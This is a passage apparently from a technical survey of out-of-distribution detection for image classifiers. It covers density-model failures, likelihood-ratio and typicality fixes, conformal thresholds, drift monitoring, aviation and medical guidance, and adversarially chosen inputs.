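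Kamkari and colleagues object that a poor fit can't be the cause, because foreign images can have higher likelihoods than images the model generates itself. But the same happens in the example with a million images, where the fit is nearly perfect. In their own account, the model departs from the true density on a set of small volume, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to give foreign images low likelihoods, and this did not reduce the likelihoods of familiar ones. A model can therefore fit familiar images well without giving foreign images high likelihoods. The experiment does not show whether the true density is high at the foreign images, because familiar test images provide almost no evidence about the density in regions where they never occur.

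Density models mistakenly assign high likelihood mostly to simple images, probably because the models rely on local patterns that many kinds of image share. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood under a Fashion-MNIST model and its share of black background pixels. A handwritten digit has a large, easily predicted background, and the high likelihood of those pixels outweighs the low likelihood of the pen strokes.

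### Density and the choice of coordinates

A third explanation is that density depends on the units used for the input. As with the light sensor and its two scales, a smooth, invertible re-encoding of the pixels can reverse which of two images has the higher density, so a density threshold has no fixed meaning. According to Kamkari and colleagues, Le Lan and Dinh argue that this causes the paradox.

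Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so re-encoding can't give an input outside the support a higher density than one inside it. This argument applies to a perfect model when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution supports are disjoint, but not to a fitted flow, because its density is positive everywhere.

The choice of coordinates can't be the whole cause, though. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values doesn't change the probabilities. But when Ren and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.095 on images of house numbers. Estimation error could explain the failure in both kinds of model, and the difference between density and probability explains why the error goes unnoticed.

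### When a better fit gives worse detection

Even a density model with no estimation error might still not give the best detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data from N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), where the engineer chooses μ. Setting μ = 0 reproduces the familiar distribution exactly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ towards minus infinity makes the fit arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC to its maximum of 0.921, because the score then ranks inputs by how large they are. The AUROC already reaches 0.921, to three decimal places, at μ = −2.

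The model with μ = −2 has a higher AUROC than the correct model only because the unfamiliar data lies on the right. If that data came from N(−2, 1) instead, the μ = −2 model's AUROC would be 0.145, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. The best ranking depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator.

Li and colleagues found the same tension in real features. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the mixture fit familiar data steadily worse but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images eventually fell as the likelihood of the faces rose. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected plants and animals from iNaturalist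 fairly well but did very badly on photographs of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies without having trained on them.

Part of the difficulty is that a density model captures distinctions that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed, so an accurate model of breeds would score almost any dog as more anomalous than a cat.

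### Testing for typical likelihoods

The simplest repair flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues works on a batch of M inputs:

1. Estimate the entropy H as the average of −log p(x) over the training data.
2. Compute the average of −log p(x) over the new batch and take its distance from H.
3. Draw many batches of M images from held-back familiar data and compute the same distance for each.
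4. Flag the new batch if its distance exceeds 99% of those.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging 1% of in-distribution batches. Averaging over a batch reduces random variation, so the test can detect a smaller shift in likelihood. A larger batch does not help if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs have the same average likelihood. The test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images in each. With a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, it flagged about 1% of batches of NotMNIST letters at every batch size tried, no more than expected by chance.

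Zhang and colleagues think the test works because it compensates for a known error in the models, whether or not typicality is the right concept. They also show that no score computed from the density alone can detect certain shifts. For example, if we move every point of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin, each point keeps the same density under the original Gaussian, so the distribution of scores doesn't change.

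### Comparing two likelihoods

Ren and colleagues try to cancel the influence of the background by dividing by the likelihood from a second model. They change a random 10–20% of the values in each training input, which destroys the detailed structure but preserves overall statistics, and train a model of the same design on the result. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is this background model. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

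Suppose a picture of a shirt has 400 background pixels and 384 clothing pixels, while a handwritten digit has 650 background pixels and 134 ink pixels. Both models assign each background pixel a log-probability of −0.1. The main model assigns −3 to each clothing pixel and −4 to each ink pixel, while the background model assigns −4 to both. The main model's log-likelihoods are −1,192 for the shirt and −601 for the digit, so the digit looks more familiar. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihoods gives scores of 384 for the shirt and 0 for the digit.

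This correction raised the AUROC of PixelCNN++ from 0.089 to 0.994 for distinguishing clothing images from digits, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Ren and colleagues also tested it on bacterial DNA, training on ten classes discovered before 2011 and treating classes discovered after 2016 as unfamiliar. The plain likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C in a sequence, and the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755.

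The ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because re-encoding the input multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the definition of an anomaly then depends on the background model, much as it depends on the reference measure in the work of Steinwart and colleagues. The method also assumes that both models describe the background equally well. Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of corruption on a different out-of-distribution dataset from the one they tested on, though they also report a way to tune it with simulated examples.

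### Adding local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues return to the geometry of small volumes. A model in three dimensions could place nearly all its probability on a flat sheet about 1 wide in two directions and 10⁻⁸ thick, and the remaining millionth of its probability on a distant thread about 1 long and 10⁻⁸ thick in the other two directions. The thread's volume is 10⁻⁸ of the sheet's, so its density is 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸ = 100 times as high. Yet only about one sample in a million would come from the thread.

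The sheet is locally two-dimensional and the thread one-dimensional. If out-of-distribution images form a set of lower dimension than the in-distribution images, a model can give them a high density while assigning the set almost no probability. This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction, because a model that gave a high density to a set of higher dimension would have to assign it a noticeable share of the total probability, and would then generate such images.

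The detector therefore accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. Estimators based on neighbouring samples can't measure this dimension, because the model generates no samples near a foreign image. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues instead compute how the generated image changes when each number in z changes slightly, and count the independent directions in which the change exceeds a small cutoff chosen using familiar data. For diffusion models, they derive a similar count from the directions in which the model removes noise.

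The table gives their AUROC figures for a flow.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

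The ratio does much worse here than in the original experiments, which used a different kind of model. It was designed to fix the paradox, but it also ruins a case that already worked, the detection of CIFAR-10 images by a model trained on house numbers.

The last column somewhat overstates the detector's performance. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false alarm rate in many ways, and Kamkari and colleagues score it by the best combination at each rate. Finding that combination requires unfamiliar examples. Scoring by the best combination also means that the pair can never do worse than the likelihood alone, since the dimension threshold can always be switched off. The improvements in the first three rows are still too large to dismiss, and they support the geometric explanation.

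### Testing the noise behind an image

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests the list z instead of using the likelihood or the local dimension, which it notes takes too much computation for modern flows. If an image is familiar, the 3,072 numbers in its z should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how well the numbers fit that distribution, and a second statistic uses their frequency spectrum to check for repeating patterns. The method, SITN, converts each statistic into its rank among familiar images and takes the larger rank as the score.

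Using the same flows, they compared it with the likelihood, a typicality test for single images, and DoSE, which looks for rare values of several model statistics, including the likelihood. The figures are AUROC values.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
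| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. SITN's lowest score was 0.60, for changes in contrast.

Even for a perfect flow, the theory guarantees only that unfamiliar images as a group can't map to Gaussian noise. A single unfamiliar image can still map to a list that passes both tests. Real flows leave visible patches in z when an image has a large plain background, so the method also flags some ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

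### Typicality in the features of pretrained networks

All these repairs start from pixels, and near-misses remain difficult for them. *Forte*, by Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), looks for atypical inputs in the features of three large pretrained networks: CLIP, which learned to match images with text, ViT-MSN, which learned from unlabelled images, and DINOv2. In each feature space, it computes four statistics for every new input:

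- Precision is 1 if the input falls inside a ball around any reference image, where each ball reaches that image's k-th nearest reference neighbour.
- Recall is the share of reference images inside a ball around the input, which reaches the k-th nearest of the other new inputs.
- Density is meant to measure how crowded the reference sample is around the input, although the printed formula is just recall divided by k.
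- Coverage is 1 if the nearest reference image is closer than the edge of the input's own ball.

Ganguly and colleagues compute the same statistics for held-out familiar images, fit a density estimate or a one-class support vector machine to them, and flag new inputs whose statistics are rare. Precision alone describes a union of balls with a separate radius for each sample.

With a mixture of Gaussians as the final step, Forte had an AUROC of 0.976 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.569 for DoSE and 0.548 for the typicality test. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.983 on NINCO and 0.950 on SSB-Hard, a collection of closely related classes. Its FPR@95 on SSB-Hard was 22.3%, but Ganguly and colleagues use the opposite convention for this metric and count familiar images wrongly flagged.

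These figures are not directly comparable with those of detectors that score each input separately, because recall and coverage depend on the other inputs in the batch. If a batch contains one photograph of an aeroplane among photographs of pets, the aeroplane's nearest fellow inputs are far away, so its ball is large and may contain many reference images, which can make it look familiar. If the same photograph is in a batch of other aeroplanes, its ball is small and probably contains no reference images, so it probably looks unfamiliar. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Forte a two-sample test and say this is rarely a problem in production. It could matter for a car that meets a single unfamiliar object.

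Better features probably account for some, but not all, of the improvement. Ganguly and colleagues also fitted the same kinds of density estimate directly to CLIP features, and compared this baseline with Forte on artificial pictures of golden retrievers. Depending on how the pictures were made, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.81 for the baseline and between 0.68 and 0.98 for Forte. Forte also used two more networks and the rest of the batch, so the comparison does not isolate the value of its four statistics.

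## Setting the alarm threshold and running the detector

Engineers often set a detector's threshold λ so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass. These inputs form the calibration sample, which must not include any inputs used to build the detector. For example, with the nearest-neighbour score and k = 1, every reference input is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold set on the reference sample would be zero and the detector would flag almost every new input.

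### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that work for any distribution, gives an exact version of this rule. For n calibration inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as S(x)) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, it flags x if at most 49 of them score as high as x or higher.

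If x and the calibration inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, x is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in their joint ranking. The detector raises an alarm for 50 of those places, so the false-alarm rate is 5%, or lower if scores tie. This holds for any score and any number of input dimensions.

The guarantee covers only familiar inputs. A detector that gave every photograph a random score would satisfy it but would also flag only 5% of aeroplanes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that how well a detector flags outliers depends on the score.

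The 5% is also an average over all familiar inputs. If 1% of them are night-time photographs, the detector could flag every one of those and 4% of the rest.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over calibration samples. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that the rate may be higher for the particular sample an engineer has. With 999 calibration inputs, the actual rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, so 95% of samples give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 inputs, the range is 1.7% to 10%.

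*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lowers the p-value cutoff to limit the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds α. The engineer chooses the largest acceptable chance, δ, then searches for the highest cutoff that keeps the chance at or below δ. For 999 inputs, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.041.

This guarantee still assumes the engineer fixes α before looking at the results. Someone who tries several thresholds and keeps the most convenient one needs a stronger guarantee. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) provides a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds for all thresholds at once.

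### When there are no alarms

If 3,000 independent deployment inputs all fall inside the region, the earlier bound of 3/m for m inputs implies, with 95% confidence, that the probability of an input falling outside it is at most about 0.1%. (If the probability were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no alarms would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.) A service that receives a million inputs a day could still get up to about 1,000 a day outside the region. The bound applies only to the conditions that produced the 3,000 inputs, so a sample from July may not represent the inputs in December.

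This calculation is appropriate when familiar inputs almost never fall outside the region. If the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, 3,000 familiar inputs should produce about 150 alarms, and the chance of no alarms is about 10⁻⁶⁷. Zero alarms would suggest a fault, such as a camera that keeps sending the same frame.

An excess of alarms can be hard to interpret. If the detector raises 200 alarms when 150 are expected, the excess is about four standard deviations, provided the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. But if the threshold was set from 999 calibration inputs, the false-alarm rate is uncertain, and accounting for that uncertainty reduces the excess to about two standard deviations.

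### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose 100 of a million inputs are unfamiliar. The detector catches 95 of them and flags 5% of the familiar ones, which adds 49,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in 527 is genuine. At 30 seconds each, checking every alarm takes about 417 hours, and a person who has dismissed 500 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too. AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

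An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration sample, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration samples.

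The procedure needs a lot of calibration data when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Flagging 95 inputs in a million at α = 0.1 requires each of their p-values to be at most 0.0000095. With n calibration inputs, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the procedure needs at least 105,000 calibration inputs. With only that many, all 95 flagged inputs would also have to score higher than every calibration input.

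### How costs set the threshold

If accepting an unfamiliar input costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_alarm, the detector should flag an input when

P(unfamiliar | score) · C_miss > P(familiar | score) · C_alarm.

In the example used to discuss FPR@95, familiar scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar scores follow one centred on 3. If 100 inputs in a million are again unfamiliar, a threshold of 1.64 catches 75 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms, while a threshold of 3.72 catches only 36 but raises 100 false alarms. The lower threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to imagine for a pet classifier but quite possible for a system on an aircraft.

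Engineers usually can't solve the inequality because they rarely know how unfamiliar inputs will score. They can more easily find out how many alarms the staff can handle. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* uses workload to set the cutoff for an algorithm that predicts which patients will get worse. The study did not test whether this helps patients. According to the paper, that also depends on how alerts reach staff, when staff can silence them and how they respond.

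A team that can check 200 alarms a day from a million inputs needs a false-alarm rate of at most 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 calibration inputs. But a detector whose threshold is set by workload alone may miss too many out-of-distribution inputs.

### What happens after an alarm

The pet classifier can withhold its answer, but an aircraft about to land needs something else to take over. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for an air taxi whose network looks for people on the landing pad. When a monitor rejects the operating conditions or the camera image, the system ignores the network's output, disables automatic landing and hands control to a pilot. The pilot sees a warning light, a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds and the camera image.

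Stopping a landing has its own risks. If the network mistakenly reports a person on the pad, the aircraft can hover and look again or fly to another site. Torens and colleagues warn that the aircraft can run out of these options, and that an attacker could cause enough false reports to keep aircraft from landing.

Their network processes up to 15 images a second. At that speed, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject an average of 45 familiar images a minute. Waiting for several rejections in a row before raising an alarm prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and tend to be rejected together. Torens and colleagues also discuss the danger of switching rapidly between the network and its fallback. One remedy is to end an alarm only when the score has fallen well below the level that started it.

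### Operational design domains

Safety engineers often begin with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which designers intend a system to work. The idea comes from road vehicles, where an ODD might specify the heaviest rain or strongest wind that a vehicle should handle. A car designed for American roads is outside its ODD in Britain. Hodge and colleagues explain that the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, applies only within the ODD.

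They want developers to set measurable requirements for detectors, such as a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also caution against treating these figures as proof of safety. A system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%, and an unfamiliar input may be safe.

Torens and colleagues used a drone in place of an air taxi for their flight tests. Its ODD covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second, camera tilts up to 10 degrees and a fixed area of an airfield. Sensors measure these conditions directly, so the monitor doesn't have to infer them from an image. Altitude, speed and tilt form a three-dimensional space, and dividing each into ten steps gives 1,000 cells, few enough to collect data in all of them.

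However, such a monitor checks only the conditions that somebody listed. For one flight, the team covered the camera lens with three layers of transparent tape, which blurred the images without affecting altitude, speed or tilt. The team's second monitor checked image properties. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of variety in the pixel values) were similar with and without the tape, but the measure of edges was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. Without the edge measure, this monitor would probably have missed the blur.

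The team made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images, of which they labelled a random 587.

| Images | Share of detections that were correct | Share of mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The ODD therefore excluded many images on which the network did badly. Six of the flights were deliberately flown outside the ODD's limits on altitude, speed or tilt, so the improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Even within the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins.

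Torens and colleagues do not report how many images their monitors rejected, and they had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot. Published alarm rates from detectors in routine service are hard to find, so it is hard to judge whether the thresholds people choose are workable.

### What regulators ask for

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, says in the second issue of its machine learning guidance (March 2024) that applicants should design systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. The two checks detect different problems. If a network learned from images taken at heights spread evenly between 20 and 50 metres, a range check would catch a single flight at 80 metres, but only a distribution check would reveal that the whole fleet now flies at 48 metres, where there is too little training data for such frequent use.

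Under the guidance, applicants should also record the monitoring results, teach users how to respond to them, and warn users of unsafe conditions in time to act. These objectives don't include a numerical alarm rate, so applicants have to justify their own.

EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it proposed a third issue of the guidance, with comments due by 12 August. This issue extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). If nobody can take over, the fallback has to be automatic. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an applicant will detect and manage data drift, a gradual change in the inputs, after deployment.

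The US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft issued in January 2025, addresses the management of medical devices over their whole life. In practice, monitoring can lag well behind deployment. *State of the AI* describes a radiology programme that dates from 2019 but began monitoring its algorithms in earnest only in spring 2024.

### Detecting drift

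*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* argues that hospitals should monitor the images a network receives as well as its accuracy, because accuracy is unlikely to reveal a covariate shift unless performance differs greatly between classes.

Correct answers may also arrive too late to check the threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a cancer classifier whose developers set its threshold on historical data and reviewed it after two weeks of live use. They did not yet know which patients had cancer, so they compared how often the classifier and the first human reader would recall patients for further tests. They aimed to keep the classifier's rate no more than two percentage points above the reader's. An engineer can similarly use a detector's alarm rate as an early sign that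 something has changed.

Drift can be sudden, as when the lights fail in a warehouse where a robot works, or slow, as when crops grow around a farm robot. Slow drift is hard to see in daily figures. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 inputs a day and its average number of alarms rises from 50 to 60. Since the daily count normally varies by about 7, one day with 60 alarms is unremarkable. A CUSUM chart, a method that *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists among those used for clinical AI, adds up the small excesses:

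Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + alarms on day t − 55).

At 50 alarms a day, the total keeps falling back to zero. At 60, it grows by about 5 a day and passes a limit of 35 after roughly a week.

### Updating the region

Some alarms are caused by harmless novelties. If people start photographing a new breed of dog and the classifier recognises it correctly, adding those photographs to the reference sample prevents needless alarms. If the classifier gets the breed wrong, adding them would extend the trusted region beyond the competence region, so the engineer should first label the photographs, retrain the network and test it. Hodge and colleagues want developers to investigate the source of a novelty before training on it, and then to update the ODD and the safety case. The revised detector needs a new threshold, set on familiar inputs that it did not learn from.

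Automating this by adding every accepted input to the reference sample is risky. In the number-line example with balls of radius 0.5, the region around the sample 5.0 ends at 5.5. The detector accepts 5.4, and adding it moves the edge to 5.9. It then accepts 5.8, which moves the edge to 6.3. After ten such steps, the region reaches 9.5 without an alarm. An attacker could do this deliberately, and a lens that slowly fogs up could have the same effect.

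Drift also stays hidden if the threshold automatically resets so that 5% of recent inputs raise an alarm. The alarm rate then stays at 5% however much the inputs change, so the CUSUM chart stays flat.

To prevent both problems, engineers can keep the original reference and calibration samples unchanged and compare every proposed update with them. They should also have a random sample of accepted inputs checked by hand, because the alarm log doesn't include the unfamiliar inputs that the detector missed.

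## Failures that an accurate region does not prevent

Suppose a detector used the exact support of the familiar inputs, flagging every input outside it and accepting every input inside it. People would no longer act on the answer "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane. But the classifier could still be wrong about photographs the detector accepts, because the support describes only which inputs can occur, not how often they occur or what the correct answers are.

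### Familiar inputs in new proportions

Suppose 90% of the reference photographs show pets in daylight and 10% show them at night. The classifier correctly classifies 99% of the daylight photographs and 80% of the night ones. In winter, people take more of their photographs after dark.

| Share taken at night | Overall accuracy | Share of errors that occur at night |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.1% | 69% |
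| 30% | 93.3% | 90% |
| 60% | 87.6% | 97% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 100% |

When the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 60%, the error rate rises from 2.9% to 12.4%. The detector raises no alarms, because every photograph is of a kind that the reference sample contained.

If no input becomes more than Λ times as common as before, the error rate can't rise by more than a factor of Λ. Here night photographs become six times as common, so the error rate can't exceed 17.4%. Without a limit on Λ, deployment could consist entirely of photographs that the classifier gets wrong. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this could happen naturally with lung scans during an outbreak of a new disease. Each scan may look normal by itself, even though many similar scans close together are suspicious.

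Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites a real example of unequal accuracy, a study in which face-classification networks trained mostly on Caucasian faces did poorly on other faces. The same architecture did better and more consistently when trained on a racially balanced dataset.

An engineer can measure accuracy separately for each group and weight the results by the groups' shares in deployment. This works only for groups that somebody thought to measure, and estimates for small groups are imprecise. A test set of 1,000 photographs would contain about 100 taken at night, so the standard error of the 80% accuracy figure would be 4 percentage points.

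Flagging inputs from a group on which the network performs worse is a poor substitute for improving the network. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejecting some groups more often than others can itself be harmful. They prefer collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning.

### When the correct answer changes

Suppose a city uses a network to decide from a photograph whether a dog needs a licence, and the council adds a breed to the list of those that need one. The photographs stay the same, but the correct answer for that breed changes. If the breed appears in 5% of photographs, a network that was 99% accurate is now about 94% accurate.

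The correct answers can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which is the reverse of covariate shift. A detector that uses only inputs can't detect this change, because the distribution of every score it could compute stays the same too. Goldwasser and colleagues exclude such changes from their theory and give the example of a filter for illegal images that stays in use after the law changes.

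Detecting the change requires new labels, but not necessarily many. Suppose a person checks 100 random answers and raises an alarm if at least four are wrong. If accuracy is still 99%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If accuracy has fallen to 94%, the chance of catching the change is about 86%. The person must know the new rule, because someone using the old list would find nothing wrong.

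### Unfamiliar images and misclassified images

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs may be bad at finding the network's errors. Suppose half of all images are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on 30% of the unfamiliar images and 20% of the familiar ones. The detector would flag 60% of the wrong answers but also 47% of the right ones. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones would be only 0.57.

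In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) compared the two tasks on medical images. They sorted photographs of skin lesions by whether a ruler was visible, and breast ultrasound images by whether they had annotations written on them. They trained classifiers on 90% of the images without these artefacts and kept the other 10% as familiar test images. The 478 images with rulers or annotations were the unfamiliar test images. Neither artefact provides clinically useful information about the diagnosis.

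The experiments covered 16 detectors on two kinds of network, and each result is an average over five training runs. The table gives the AUROC for the top probability and the Mahalanobis score.

| Images and network | Top probability: artefacts | Top probability: errors | Mahalanobis: artefacts | Mahalanobis: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 0.519 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.578 |
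| Breast, ResNet-18 | 0.558 | 0.663 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG-16 | 0.524 | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.522 |

On the breast images, the Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing at finding errors, and most of the images it ranked as strange were not misclassified. The highest class probability was somewhat better at finding errors but hardly detected the artefacts. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar split with the GRAM score on ImageNet.

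To see how the artefacts affected the diagnoses, Anthony and Kamnitsas made a copy of each of the 478 images, covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. Comparing the two versions showed that an artefact can make a network more confident, and that some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. Such a diagnosis counts as correct in an ordinary accuracy test, although the network may get it wrong when the artefact is absent.

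They also used each score to discard predictions. Discarding by top probability made the remaining predictions more accurate but left about the same proportion of images with artefacts, and a larger share of those images were classified correctly only because of the artefact. Discarding by Mahalanobis score removed more of the images with artefacts, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than the original set. Using both filters in turn gave the most trustworthy predictions but discarded more predictions overall.

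The familiar test sets had only about 140 skin images and 55 breast images, so small differences between detectors mean little. The pattern also has exceptions. With one of the networks, DICE, an output score whose settings the researchers tuned on the images with artefacts, had an AUROC of 0.685 for detecting rulers and 0.678 for detecting errors.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Most guarantees for detectors assume that inputs are random draws. If a network is wrong on one accepted input in 1,000, ordinary users will rarely see an error. But an attacker who can try inputs and check the answers needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find an error, and can then send that input repeatedly. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that safety arguments about average behaviour give little assurance against someone who can force a model into rare, unsafe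 states.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner can still limit its errors if it sees the unlabelled deployment inputs before answering and may abstain on some of them. Suppose each input is a number, and the correct answer is "no" except inside one unknown interval. The learner has 1,000 training inputs between 0 and 1, all labelled "no". The "yes" interval could still lie in a gap between two neighbouring training inputs. An attacker who knows this sends 500 numbers from that gap.

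Each number is inside the support, so an exact region would accept it. But it is suspicious that 500 inputs landed in a gap that 1,000 familiar samples missed. The learner can therefore abstain in any gap with more than k deployment inputs and answer "no" everywhere else. The "yes" interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of yes-or-no classifiers:

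1. Train a classifier h on the labelled familiar inputs.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, then search again.
4. Stop when the search finds no such classifier. This takes at most 1/ε rounds, because each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch.

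The argument relies on the class containing the true rule. This rule agrees with h on the training inputs, so if h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the search would have found the true rule and continued. The algorithm also never rejects a training input, so it rejects few new inputs from the same distribution.

For the guarantee, draw n labelled training inputs and n genuine deployment inputs from the same distribution. An attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm then replaces as many of the deployment inputs as they like. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner accepts and misclassifies at most a share ε of the altered batch, and its rule rejects at most a share ε of the original genuine inputs, where

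ε = √(2V · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

and V is the VC dimension of the class. For V = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 17% with 10,000 inputs of each kind and 2% with a million. If V is a million, which a deep network can easily exceed, a million inputs give a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

To provide this protection, the learner needs a batch of deployment inputs, which a car that must react immediately doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some services could run the check afterwards, for example by scanning a day's images for ones to inspect. The error also falls only like 1/√n, compared with 1/n in ordinary learning without a shift, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate for every class.

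The share of deployment inputs that the learner rejects is at most ε plus the share that the attacker replaced. An attacker who replaces every input could therefore make the learner reject them all, which would prevent wrong answers but also shut down the service.

The true labeling rule must also stay the same after the shift, and some classifier in the class must match it. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on up to 2% of inputs both before and after the shift, no algorithm can guarantee that both the error rate and the rejection rate stay below 5%.

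In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and added 3,000 copies of each example to the test set, changing the brightness of one pixel in each copy. SelectiveNet, an existing network that can abstain, failed on these copies because its rejection rule does not use the test batch. It did very well when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters instead. A simple version of their method, which trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, had low error and few false rejections in both cases.

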